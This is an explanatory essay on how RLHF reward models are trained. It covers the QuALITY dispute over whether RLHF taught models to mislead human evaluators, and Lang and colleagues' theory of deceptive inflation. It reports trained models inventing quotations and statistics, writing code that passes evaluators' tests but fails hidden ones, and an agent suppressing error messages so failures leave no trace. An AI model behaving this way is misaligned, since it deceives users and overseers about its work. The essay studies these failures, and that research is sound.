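# How reward model training prompts shape what RLHF policies learn to optimise

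## From a judgement about two answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and gives each answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

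Developers turned to judgements because nobody can write a formula that measures how good an answer is. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter in the web edition of the same book, people and models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the score learned from these judgements depends on which messages the developers chose, what the evaluators could see, what question they had to answer, and who they were. An evaluator may be a paid labeller, a user or another model. The language model trains on this score and has no separate access to the quality the developers had in mind.

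Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A is short. It gives the temperature as about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of the pressure at sea level. Answer B is longer and friendlier. It praises the question, puts the temperature at 100 °C, describes the boiling point as a fixed property of water, and adds a tip about making tea at altitude. Only A is correct, but evaluators could prefer either answer, because many people learned at school that water boils at 100 °C.

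### Prompts, answers and judgements

The developers begin by choosing task prompts, the user messages or conversations that the answers respond to. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project to build reward models for Chinese, collected 27,861 instructions from real users and sorted them into eight main categories with dozens of subcategories. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a model for business use, says the company generated prompts synthetically, domain by domain. Either way, the selection limits the evidence. If no prompt touches on a common misconception, no evaluator has to choose between a surprising true answer and a false one that sounds familiar.

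The next step is to generate answers to each prompt. Cohere drew two per prompt from its model, at different randomness settings. Wen and colleagues drew about five per prompt from a wide range of models. Lambert reports that the field generally assumes the answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model tends to phrase things in its own way and the reward model needs to be reliable on that phrasing.

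Most developers then ask evaluators for a ranking, meaning a choice between answers, though some also ask them to rate each answer on its own. A common form is a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Much of this detail is discarded before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale and then reduced each judgement to a plain choice of one answer over the other. He also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen. If both answers about Everest had given wrong temperatures, the evaluator would still have picked one, and that choice would still have gone into the data.

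### Fitting the reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as r(A) rises further above r(B).

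Suppose 100 evaluators compare the Everest answers and 75 choose A. The score difference that best fits these votes is ln(75/25), or about 1.1, because sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75. Training finds such differences by reducing a loss, −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. At a difference of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 for each vote for A and 1.39 for each vote for B. With three times as many votes for A as for B, moving the scores further apart or closer together would raise the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

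The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 1.1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 6.1 and 5. Adding a constant to every answer's score on one prompt doesn't change the predictions, so a 3 on the Everest question and a 2 on a question about tax law do not show that the Everest answer is better. Some developers add other constraints on the scores. Wen and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls all scores towards zero. Cohere replaced the yes-or-no label with a target probability. The most reliable comparisons have a target of 0.999, which corresponds to a score difference of about 6.9, and reliable ties have a target of 0.5, which corresponds to no difference.

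Real datasets usually have one vote or a handful per pair, rather than 100, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs. Pooling lets it score answers that no evaluator has read, but it also lets errors spread. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a Bradley–Terry model compresses many aspects of quality into one number. If the winning answers in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the model may give those traits more weight everywhere, including on prompts where they have no bearing on which answer is better.

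### Training the policy

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The usual objective is to maximise

average r(answer) − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers include the penalty partly to keep the language fluent and partly because the reward model's scores become less trustworthy on text unlike the answers it learned from.

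If the policy could assign any probabilities to answers, the best solution would multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model answers the Everest question with A 40% of the time and B 60%. With a score difference of 1.1 in A's favour and λ = 1, the odds of A against B triple from 2:3 to 2:1, which raises A's probability to 67%. Halving λ would instead multiply the original odds by nine, to 6:1, and raise A's probability to 86%.

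If 75 of the 100 evaluators choose B instead, the same arithmetic with λ = 1 raises the probability of that wrong answer from 60% to 82%. This step makes the answer most evaluators chose more likely, whether or not it is correct.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the reward model that doesn't change the policy. Developers draw N answers, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. With N = 4 and a reward model that ranks A above B, best-of-N returns the correct answer whenever at least one of the four draws is A, which happens 87% of the time. If the reward model ranks B above A, best-of-N returns the wrong answer 97% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so a difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 5. Developers use best-of-N both to answer users and to produce training examples. Cohere, for instance, scored answers from several specialised models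 and trained further on the highest-scoring ones.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat N and the inverse of the penalty weight, 1/λ, as two ways to control optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes towards high-scoring answers. They also derive a formula for when more pressure makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong.

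### Three meanings of "prompt"

In this process, "prompt" can mean the task prompt, the reward model input, or the instructions to the evaluator. Changing any one of them can change the score difference between A and B, even if both answers stay identical.

The wording of the task prompt can also affect the judgement. Suppose the user had written that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, so it must do so on Everest too. Answer A now contradicts the user, while answer B agrees. Some evaluators will put themselves in the user's place and find A curt. If A's votes fall from 75 to 55, the fitted difference drops from 1.1 to 0.2. Evaluators may favour B more strongly if they wrote the message themselves. Lambert lists whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers among the open problems of data collection, crediting the researcher John Schulman with the inspiration. Splitting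 the two jobs is awkward in longer conversations, because somebody has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

The reward model input is the text that the reward model receives when it scores an answer. It usually contains the task prompt and the answer, but it may omit information the evaluators had. For example, the evaluators might also have had a table of boiling points by altitude, and 95 of them might have chosen A. If the developers leave the table out of the input, the reward model has to predict those choices without the information that explains them. It may still succeed because it learned some physics from its earlier training on text, or it may rely on another feature that is common among the winning answers, such as brevity.

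Lambert gives a small, real example of the same problem. To make comparison data without evaluators, a developer can ask a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then ask again without that condition. The poem that meets the condition becomes the chosen answer. Lambert warns that the stored prompt must include the condition, because otherwise the pair would train a reward model to prefer goldfish poems whose sentences start with g even when nobody asked for that. Adding text to a prompt can matter as much as leaving it out. Cohere attached synthetic preambles to its prompts, with standing instructions such as "always reply in French", and took them into account when it created the preferences. A good answer in English should score low with that preamble and high without it.

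Finally, evaluators receive instructions. When the evaluator is a language model, these are written in a judge prompt, which tells it how to grade. If the 100 evaluators are asked which answer is more accurate and are allowed to look things up, 90 might choose A, for a difference of 2.2. If they are asked which answer they would rather receive, 60 might choose B, for a difference of −0.4. In large projects, the instructions are long documents that cover many priorities and corner cases; Lambert points to the ones that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the standard arrangement, neither the reward model nor the policy receives the instructions, so they affect training only through the evaluators' choices.

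The three texts are part of the comparison task, which also includes the answers shown, any reference material and the time allowed.

### What the evaluator could see and chose to weigh

A difference between two answers can affect the reward model only if it affects an evaluator's choice. Suppose 30 of the 100 evaluators know that water boils at a lower temperature in thin air, and all 30 choose A, the correct answer. The other 70 cannot tell which figure is right, so they go by tone and detail, and four in five of them choose B. A gets 44 votes and the fitted difference is about −0.24, so the wrong answer gets the higher score. If the same people had ten minutes and a search engine, and 60 of them found the right figure, A would get 68 votes and a lead of 0.75, assuming the other 40 still split the same way.

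*From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that the choices made in collecting the data "determine which distinctions the reward model can learn". But a reward model trained on many comparisons in which evaluators could check the facts may learn a general tendency to score true statements higher, and so get the Everest pair right where most of its evaluators would not. That tendency would still have to come from comparisons in which someone could tell which statements were true.

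*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what a system did. In its examples, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator reads a log of the output. The agent can discard a command's error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. This looks like the best available behaviour to an evaluator who is not sceptical enough. If the evaluator is too sceptical, the agent does best by filling the log with extra detail, even though this makes the work itself somewhat worse. These deliberately simple mathematical examples show that RLHF can favour hiding mistakes or putting effort on display, but not how often it does.

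A difference between two answers affects the judgement only if the evaluator notices it and lets it influence the choice. Instructions only partly control which differences evaluators take into account. Some reward flattery without being told to, and Lambert observes that biases such as a preference for agreement often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give labellers.

Three overlapping terms describe what can go wrong. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition, the rate at which a model endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys. By that definition, answer B is sycophantic only if the user has hinted at 100 °C; in reply to the neutral question, it is an ordinary error. Persuasiveness is how strongly an answer moves an evaluator to accept it, whether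 or not it is right. B's confident explanation about fixed properties of water is persuasive in this sense even if the user had no opinion.

Reward hacking is the broadest of the terms. The score used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without raising that quality, or while lowering it. A policy that learns to give answer B because B scores well is reward hacking, and so is the agent that throws away its error messages. The definition doesn't require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it.

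### Current practice

Developers now mix several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution, and from training on rubrics, where a language model grades the answer against a list of criteria. A program could check answers to the Everest question by looking for a figure close to 70 °C, but this check would not show whether A is too terse. The paper notes that developers may want to reward style or length as well as correctness.

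The kind of reward affects where to look when something goes wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a verifiable reward favours bad answers, somebody has specified the check badly. A learned reward that favours bad answers may be accurately reflecting what the raters preferred.

*Command A* describes how Cohere combined these methods in one model. For code, the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, or −1.0 if the reply contained no valid code, combined with preferences between programs. For safety and for languages other than English, Cohere used preference pairs. For general instructions, human annotators rated two answers and rewrote the better one if it fell short of the top rating. Cohere trained the reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by a group of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 better ones. It also used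 language models as judges, for example to check synthetic mathematics problems. Finally, it refined the model's writing style with best-of-N and repeated rounds of preference training until human ratings no longer improved.

It is less clear how much of the judging can be left to models. Wen and colleagues collected a small set of human labels, trained a reward model on it, and used that model to filter a much larger set of labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The final dataset has 37,618 comparisons labelled by people and 332,370 labelled by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on both agreed with human choices on 83% of comparisons for real users' instructions, against 75% for the best existing reward model they tested. They conclude that AI-generated labels alone do not fully capture human preferences. But the annotators who labelled the test set followed the same procedure as those who labelled the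 human part of the training data, which should have given the new reward model some advantage.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a sharper move away from human labelling. DeepSeek used rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced the conventional reward model, which learns to give each answer a single score, with the policy itself. The policy grades answers using rubrics and is trained to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a minimal set of human annotations. In such a system, the wording of the criteria determines much of what thousands of separate human choices used to determine.

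Lambert writes that the exact mix of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

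## A reward model that never saw the passage: the QuALITY dispute

In the Everest example, developers left a table of boiling points out of the reward model's input, although the evaluators had used it. A widely discussed experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people had a similar omission, and researchers disagree about how much of the result the omission explains.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on reading comprehension and programming, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. (The lead author is not the Wen of CHEEMS, and from here on "Wen" means this team.) People accepted more of the answers from after the training, although hardly any more of them were correct.

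### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to pick an option and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

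For the reading task, the team trained with two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples of people judging arguments about QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues had collected these examples for an earlier study of debate between models. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers to a prompt they submit.

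No comparable set of human judgements existed for programs, so the team imitated the evaluators with a rule. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Its rewards correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two human evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

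Human evaluators made the final judgements. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per reading question, with the passage on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The team had already dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer.

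### More convincing, hardly more correct

Evaluators rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both the starting model and the trained one got wrong, so easier questions cannot explain the change.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
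|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than chance. This may be partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong. But doubt cannot explain the rise in false positives, because an evaluator has to lean towards believing a wrong answer to approve it.

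Carelessness doesn't explain the rise either. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models. On programs from the trained model, they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. The statistical support is weakest for programming, where only ten people took part and the p-value was 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both reading experiments.

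Training had changed the model's arguments. Asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, both the starting model and the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. The starting model gave a vague chain of reasoning. The trained model produced what looked like two long quotations that named economists and gave gains of billions of dollars a year. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. The starting model also invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments were less consistent than the trained model's and sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

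In programming, the trained model wrote wrong programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied on running tests instead. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator found its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

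### A control with a perfect reward

To test whether the training reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with a reward for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed all the tests. People then judged a random 160 of the 250 questions from each dataset. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading task, the new arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because the reward didn't depend on how well the policy explained its answers.

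This control rules out the idea that any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have misled people to the same degree. It does not show what was wrong with the original reward, because it removed two possible problems at once. The reward models may have picked up human weaknesses, such as trust in confident statistics, which is how Wen and colleagues interpret the result. Or the reward models may have lacked the information needed to recognise a correct answer.

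### What the reward model received

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that missing information explains the result. They had planned to build on the experiment and found the problem while rerunning its published code. During policy training, both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. The task-specific model had not received passages in its own training either.

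The policy also saw only part of each passage, because the code cut passages to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient in 86 to 88% of cases. A policy that answered every question correctly when the shortened passage was sufficient, and guessed otherwise, would score only about 57%, unless the wording of the options hinted at the answer. In the original experiment, accuracy was about 52% before training with the general reward model and about 50% after it.

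Suppose a story explains why a lighthouse keeper leaves his post, and a question asks whether he left because he has debts or because his sister has written to him. One hundred evaluators read equally good arguments for the two answers but not the story, so 50 choose the correct answer and 50 the wrong one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the scores a reward model learns for the correct and wrong answers is ln(50/50), or zero.

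Next, the evaluators compare two arguments for the same option, one plain and one with an invented quotation. Eighty prefer the one with the quotation, which gives it a lead of ln(80/20), or about 1.39. With a penalty weight λ of 1, training multiplies the odds of an invented quotation by four. If 20% of the policy's answers contained one before training, 50% do afterwards. The odds of a correct answer don't change, because even a policy that had memorised the story would get no extra reward for answering correctly.

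Training can also lower the share of correct answers. QuALITY's wrong options were the ones that had fooled the most people, so they may be easier to argue for. If 55 of the 100 evaluators choose the wrong option, the share falls from 50% to 45%. If the evaluators have the story and 70 of them choose correctly, the share rises from 50% to 70%.

A reward model without the passage can reward correctness in one other way, by memorising the right option for each question in its training data. That would help only if the policy were trained on the same questions, and neither model would learn how to read a story.

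The missing text could also explain why each policy that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code ended up choosing one letter about 98% of the time, A for some policies and B for others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which they had not known. A working reward would have penalised a policy that always answered B on every question whose answer was A. This reward did not, so training did not push the policies back towards an even split.

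Only a small score advantage for B is then needed to raise its share from 88.5% to 98%. Those shares correspond to odds of 7.7 to 1 and 49 to 1, and in the idealised formula for the trained policy, an advantage of 1.85 times λ makes up the difference. Any quirk of the reward model could produce that advantage, including one unrelated to the stories.

### The corrected run

For their main test, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy. They switched from the original starting model, Llama 2, to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1. They also asked the policy to reason before naming its answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the judging instructions in the debate study. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again cut the policy's passages and removed them from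 the reward model's input.

| Run with the general reward model | Starting model | Passage supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | 482 tokens to the policy, none to the reward model | about 52% → about 50% |
| Chandna and colleagues, original code | Llama 2, 7B | same | fell somewhat |
| Chandna and colleagues, corrected | Llama 3.1, 8B | full story to both | 49% → 72% |
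| Chandna and colleagues, text removed again | Llama 3.1, 8B | shortened for the policy, none to the reward model | stayed close to chance |

In the corrected run the proxy reward and accuracy rose together, and the policy's answers became fairly evenly divided between A and B. (The training log gives a rise from 36% to 70%. A starting point below chance probably reflects answers that reached the length limit before naming a letter, a problem that Chandna and colleagues describe in the early part of the run.)

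The last two rows of the table differ only in the text supplied, so they are the clearest evidence that the missing passage mattered. The policy learned to answer the questions when it and the reward model were both given the passage, but learned almost nothing about them when neither was. No run gave the passage to only one of them, so the relative importance of the two omissions is unknown. Either would do damage on its own, because a policy without the passage has to guess, and a reward model without the passage can't reward the policy for using it.

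But the run with the text removed also weakens part of the critique, because it did not reproduce the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing and shortened passages entirely caused the reward hacking in simulation. Yet in their own run, with Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, those faults alone did not produce it. The older model, the older prompts or an interaction between them and the missing text must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the change of model from the change of prompts, and argue that the original finding is fragile whichever was responsible.

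Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if true accuracy falls. But under the broader definition from the first section, a policy that gains reward while its accuracy stays near chance is also reward hacking.

Their evidence covers one of the three experiments. They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's wrong answers would fool people more or less often than before. A policy can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more persuasive. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although its input had the same gap. Each run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, and they were working on an academic budget.

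Chandna and colleagues made only some checks of the programming experiment. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of them, and limited the policy's programs to the same length. They suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read. That could explain some of the tangled programs. It is a weaker explanation for programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the others. A reward for passing two easy tests would be expected to produce such programs. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results, although the programming result rests on ten evaluators.

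### The reply, and what the paper had disclosed

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted in December 2025. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose to imitate realistic supervision, where people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer a model gives. They pointed to earlier work in which judges also lacked the full text. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

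They also defended the word "unintended". They had designed flaws into the reward, but had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded them for deceiving people. On this account, the experiment is a "model organism", a system built with a known defect so that researchers can study its effects.

Limited information is a realistic problem and worth simulating, but this simulation was harsher than the situation it was meant to imitate. An evaluator who has three minutes with the passage can search it for a quotation and find that it isn't there, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the debate study who lacked the full story had other help, including a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. The time limit is also an odd justification for the task-specific reward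 model because, according to the original paper, the people whose judgements trained it had no time limit.

The reply also fits poorly with the paper itself, in which Wen and colleagues contrasted their "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites their work as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have partial information or little time. Readers who take the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF need to know that the reward model had no access to the passage.

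Whether the paper disclosed this is also disputed. Chandna and colleagues write that it never mentions the missing passage or the truncation. Their claim about the passage is too strong. An appendix table lists the inputs at each stage of training, and for the task-specific reward model it lists the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, so a careful reader could have noticed that the passage was missing.

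The same table lists no passage for the policy, which did receive the first 482 tokens, so a reader could equally have taken the entries as shorthand in which the question included the passage. For the general reward model, the table lists only "prompt" and two answers. This describes its training on Chatbot Arena but not what it received when it scored QuALITY answers. The table doesn't mention truncation, and the paper never explains the omission as a design choice. The critics are right that the description was inadequate, but the paper did give some of the information.

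Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position*, which Fluri co-supervised, that studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI often lack control experiments that could distinguish the behaviour from a simpler explanation. For QuALITY, such a control would compare reward models trained from the same starting model on the same human judgements, with and without the passage in their input. Llama 2's limited capacity made that impossible for most full passages, though a set of shorter stories would have allowed it.

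Both sides accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues regard this as established in theory and, for feedback from users, in practice. They dispute how much this experiment shows about training on paid labellers' judgements.

### A theory of evaluators with partial information

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, the paper by Leon Lang and colleagues that supplied the earlier example of the hidden error message, gives a general account of the incentive. Let s stand for everything that happened and G(s) for its true value. The evaluator sees only part of s, an observation o, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each possible course of events s′ is. The value that the evaluator expects, given what they saw, is

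G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The theory assumes that evaluators choose between observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these apparent values as the scores. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then recovers G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The policy that maximises G_obs is the one whose behaviour looks best to the evaluators.

The gap between apparent and true value can run in either direction. The overestimation error of s is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of failure, both measured against a policy that is truly optimal:

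- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimation error is higher, and so is the average apparent value.
- Overjustification: the average underestimation error is lower, but so is the average true value.

The lighthouse question can illustrate both. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the time spent reading an elaborate argument subtracts 0.1. An evaluator who doesn't have the story believes that a plainly argued answer has a 40% chance of being correct and an elaborately argued one 80%.

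| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain argument | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correct, elaborate argument | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, elaborate argument | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

The correct answer with a plain argument is the best response, but it looks the worst to the evaluator. Giving the correct answer with an elaborate argument is overjustification, which makes the evaluator's estimate more accurate but the response worse overall. Giving the wrong answer with an elaborate argument is deceptive inflation. The two elaborate responses look equally good, so RLHF doesn't favour either one.

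The paper's central theorem is that one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong in this way. It applies if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Take one policy that is truly optimal but doesn't look optimal, and another that looks optimal but isn't. The proof needs only the fact that, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks optimal has higher apparent value and lower true value than the truly optimal policy. So moving from the truly optimal policy to this one must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both. If overestimation rises along with apparent value, the result is called deceptive inflation. If underestimation falls along with true value, it is called overjustification.

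The QuALITY experiment only partly fits this theory. Lang and colleagues assume that the policy has complete information, but the QuALITY policy's input usually contained too little of the story to show whether its answer was wrong. Its invented quotations may have misled people without a better answer being available to it. The theory also concerns evaluators who lack information, whereas in QuALITY the reward model lacked it. Developers can repair a reward model's input by restoring the stored text and retraining, but if the evaluators never had the text, the developers need new judgements.

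A natural remedy is to model what the evaluators could see and interpret their choices accordingly. Lang and colleagues show that this can work but has a limit. The choices depend on G only through the expected values, so a change to G that leaves every expected value the same can't be detected from them. Suppose a clean log could mean a successful installation with or without suppressed error messages, and the evaluator thinks the two equally likely. Raising the value of one by 10 and lowering the other's by 10 changes none of the evaluator's choices. A learning system could therefore settle on values that reward suppression, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

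In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy, while the version that accounted for partial information found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the evaluator's choices were not informative enough. They also prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the learned values, provided the beliefs leave no ambiguity about those values. In practice, a developer would first have to find out what evaluators believe, which varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest alternatives, including mixing cheap judgements based on partial information with some expensive, fully informed ones, and letting evaluators question the policy about what they can't see.

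### When the prompt is there but has little effect

Supplying the text doesn't guarantee that a reward model uses it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports tests of reward models that score worked solutions to reasoning problems. The researchers deleted parts of the input and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the whole question generally changed them less than removing parts of the solution did. The paper concludes that the scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent and complete than on whether it answers the question.

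Some of this has a more innocent explanation. A worked solution often repeats the numbers and conditions of the problem, so the reward model can reconstruct much of the question from it. But an argument that quotes two sentences from a 5,000-token story doesn't contain enough to reconstruct much of the story.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found evidence on both sides. They measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, a set of answers with human ratings, this share was 45 to 65% for eighteen released models, compared with 26% for the human ratings. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt. Much of the apparent response to the prompt must therefore come from the answers, since answers to the same prompt tend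 to share a topic and form.

With the fixed instruction, however, the clusters largely stopped matching human ratings. The correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating fell from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the models did use the prompt to judge which sets of answers were good. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge, the fixed instruction may also have disrupted their scoring simply because it was unusual.

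Language models can also have trouble following written criteria that conflict with their initial preferences. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports tests in which language models judged answers by criteria supplied with each comparison. Each judge first chose an answer without any criteria. Where that choice conflicted with the verdict the criteria called for, accuracy was lower by an average of 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the gap may arise because the conflicting cases are harder, since the judge's first choice in them was by definition wrong.

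A developer can test whether a reward model uses its context by changing the context and keeping the answer the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored answers under prompts written for other answers and recorded how far the scores dropped. For a reading task, a developer can score the same argument with its own story and with an unrelated one. If the two scores are close, the reward model makes little use of the story when judging the argument, even though the story is in its input.

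## What labellers were told to prefer: copied summaries and evasive refusals

In the QuALITY experiment, the reward model lacked a text that the evaluators could read. Three earlier RLHF projects at OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the trained model also depends on the question and instructions that developers give evaluators. In each project, the model picked up a habit its developers did not want, and they traced at least part of it to what they had asked of the evaluators.

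### Summaries that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two of its four tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers hired through the data company Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The main models learned from about 60,000 of these labels per dataset.

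The written instructions were a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that was not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not match the text word for word. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons that they had labelled as examples.

After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, although nothing in its design favoured copying. The copying was selective. Summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before RLHF, so this selectivity does not prove that the reward model had learned which sentences mattered.

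The labellers chose the model's summaries over human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They chose a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text over the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time, and narrowly preferred it to the trained model as well.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. They checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset themselves and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. Another version of the model, trained on human-written summaries before RLHF, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. When it paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together.

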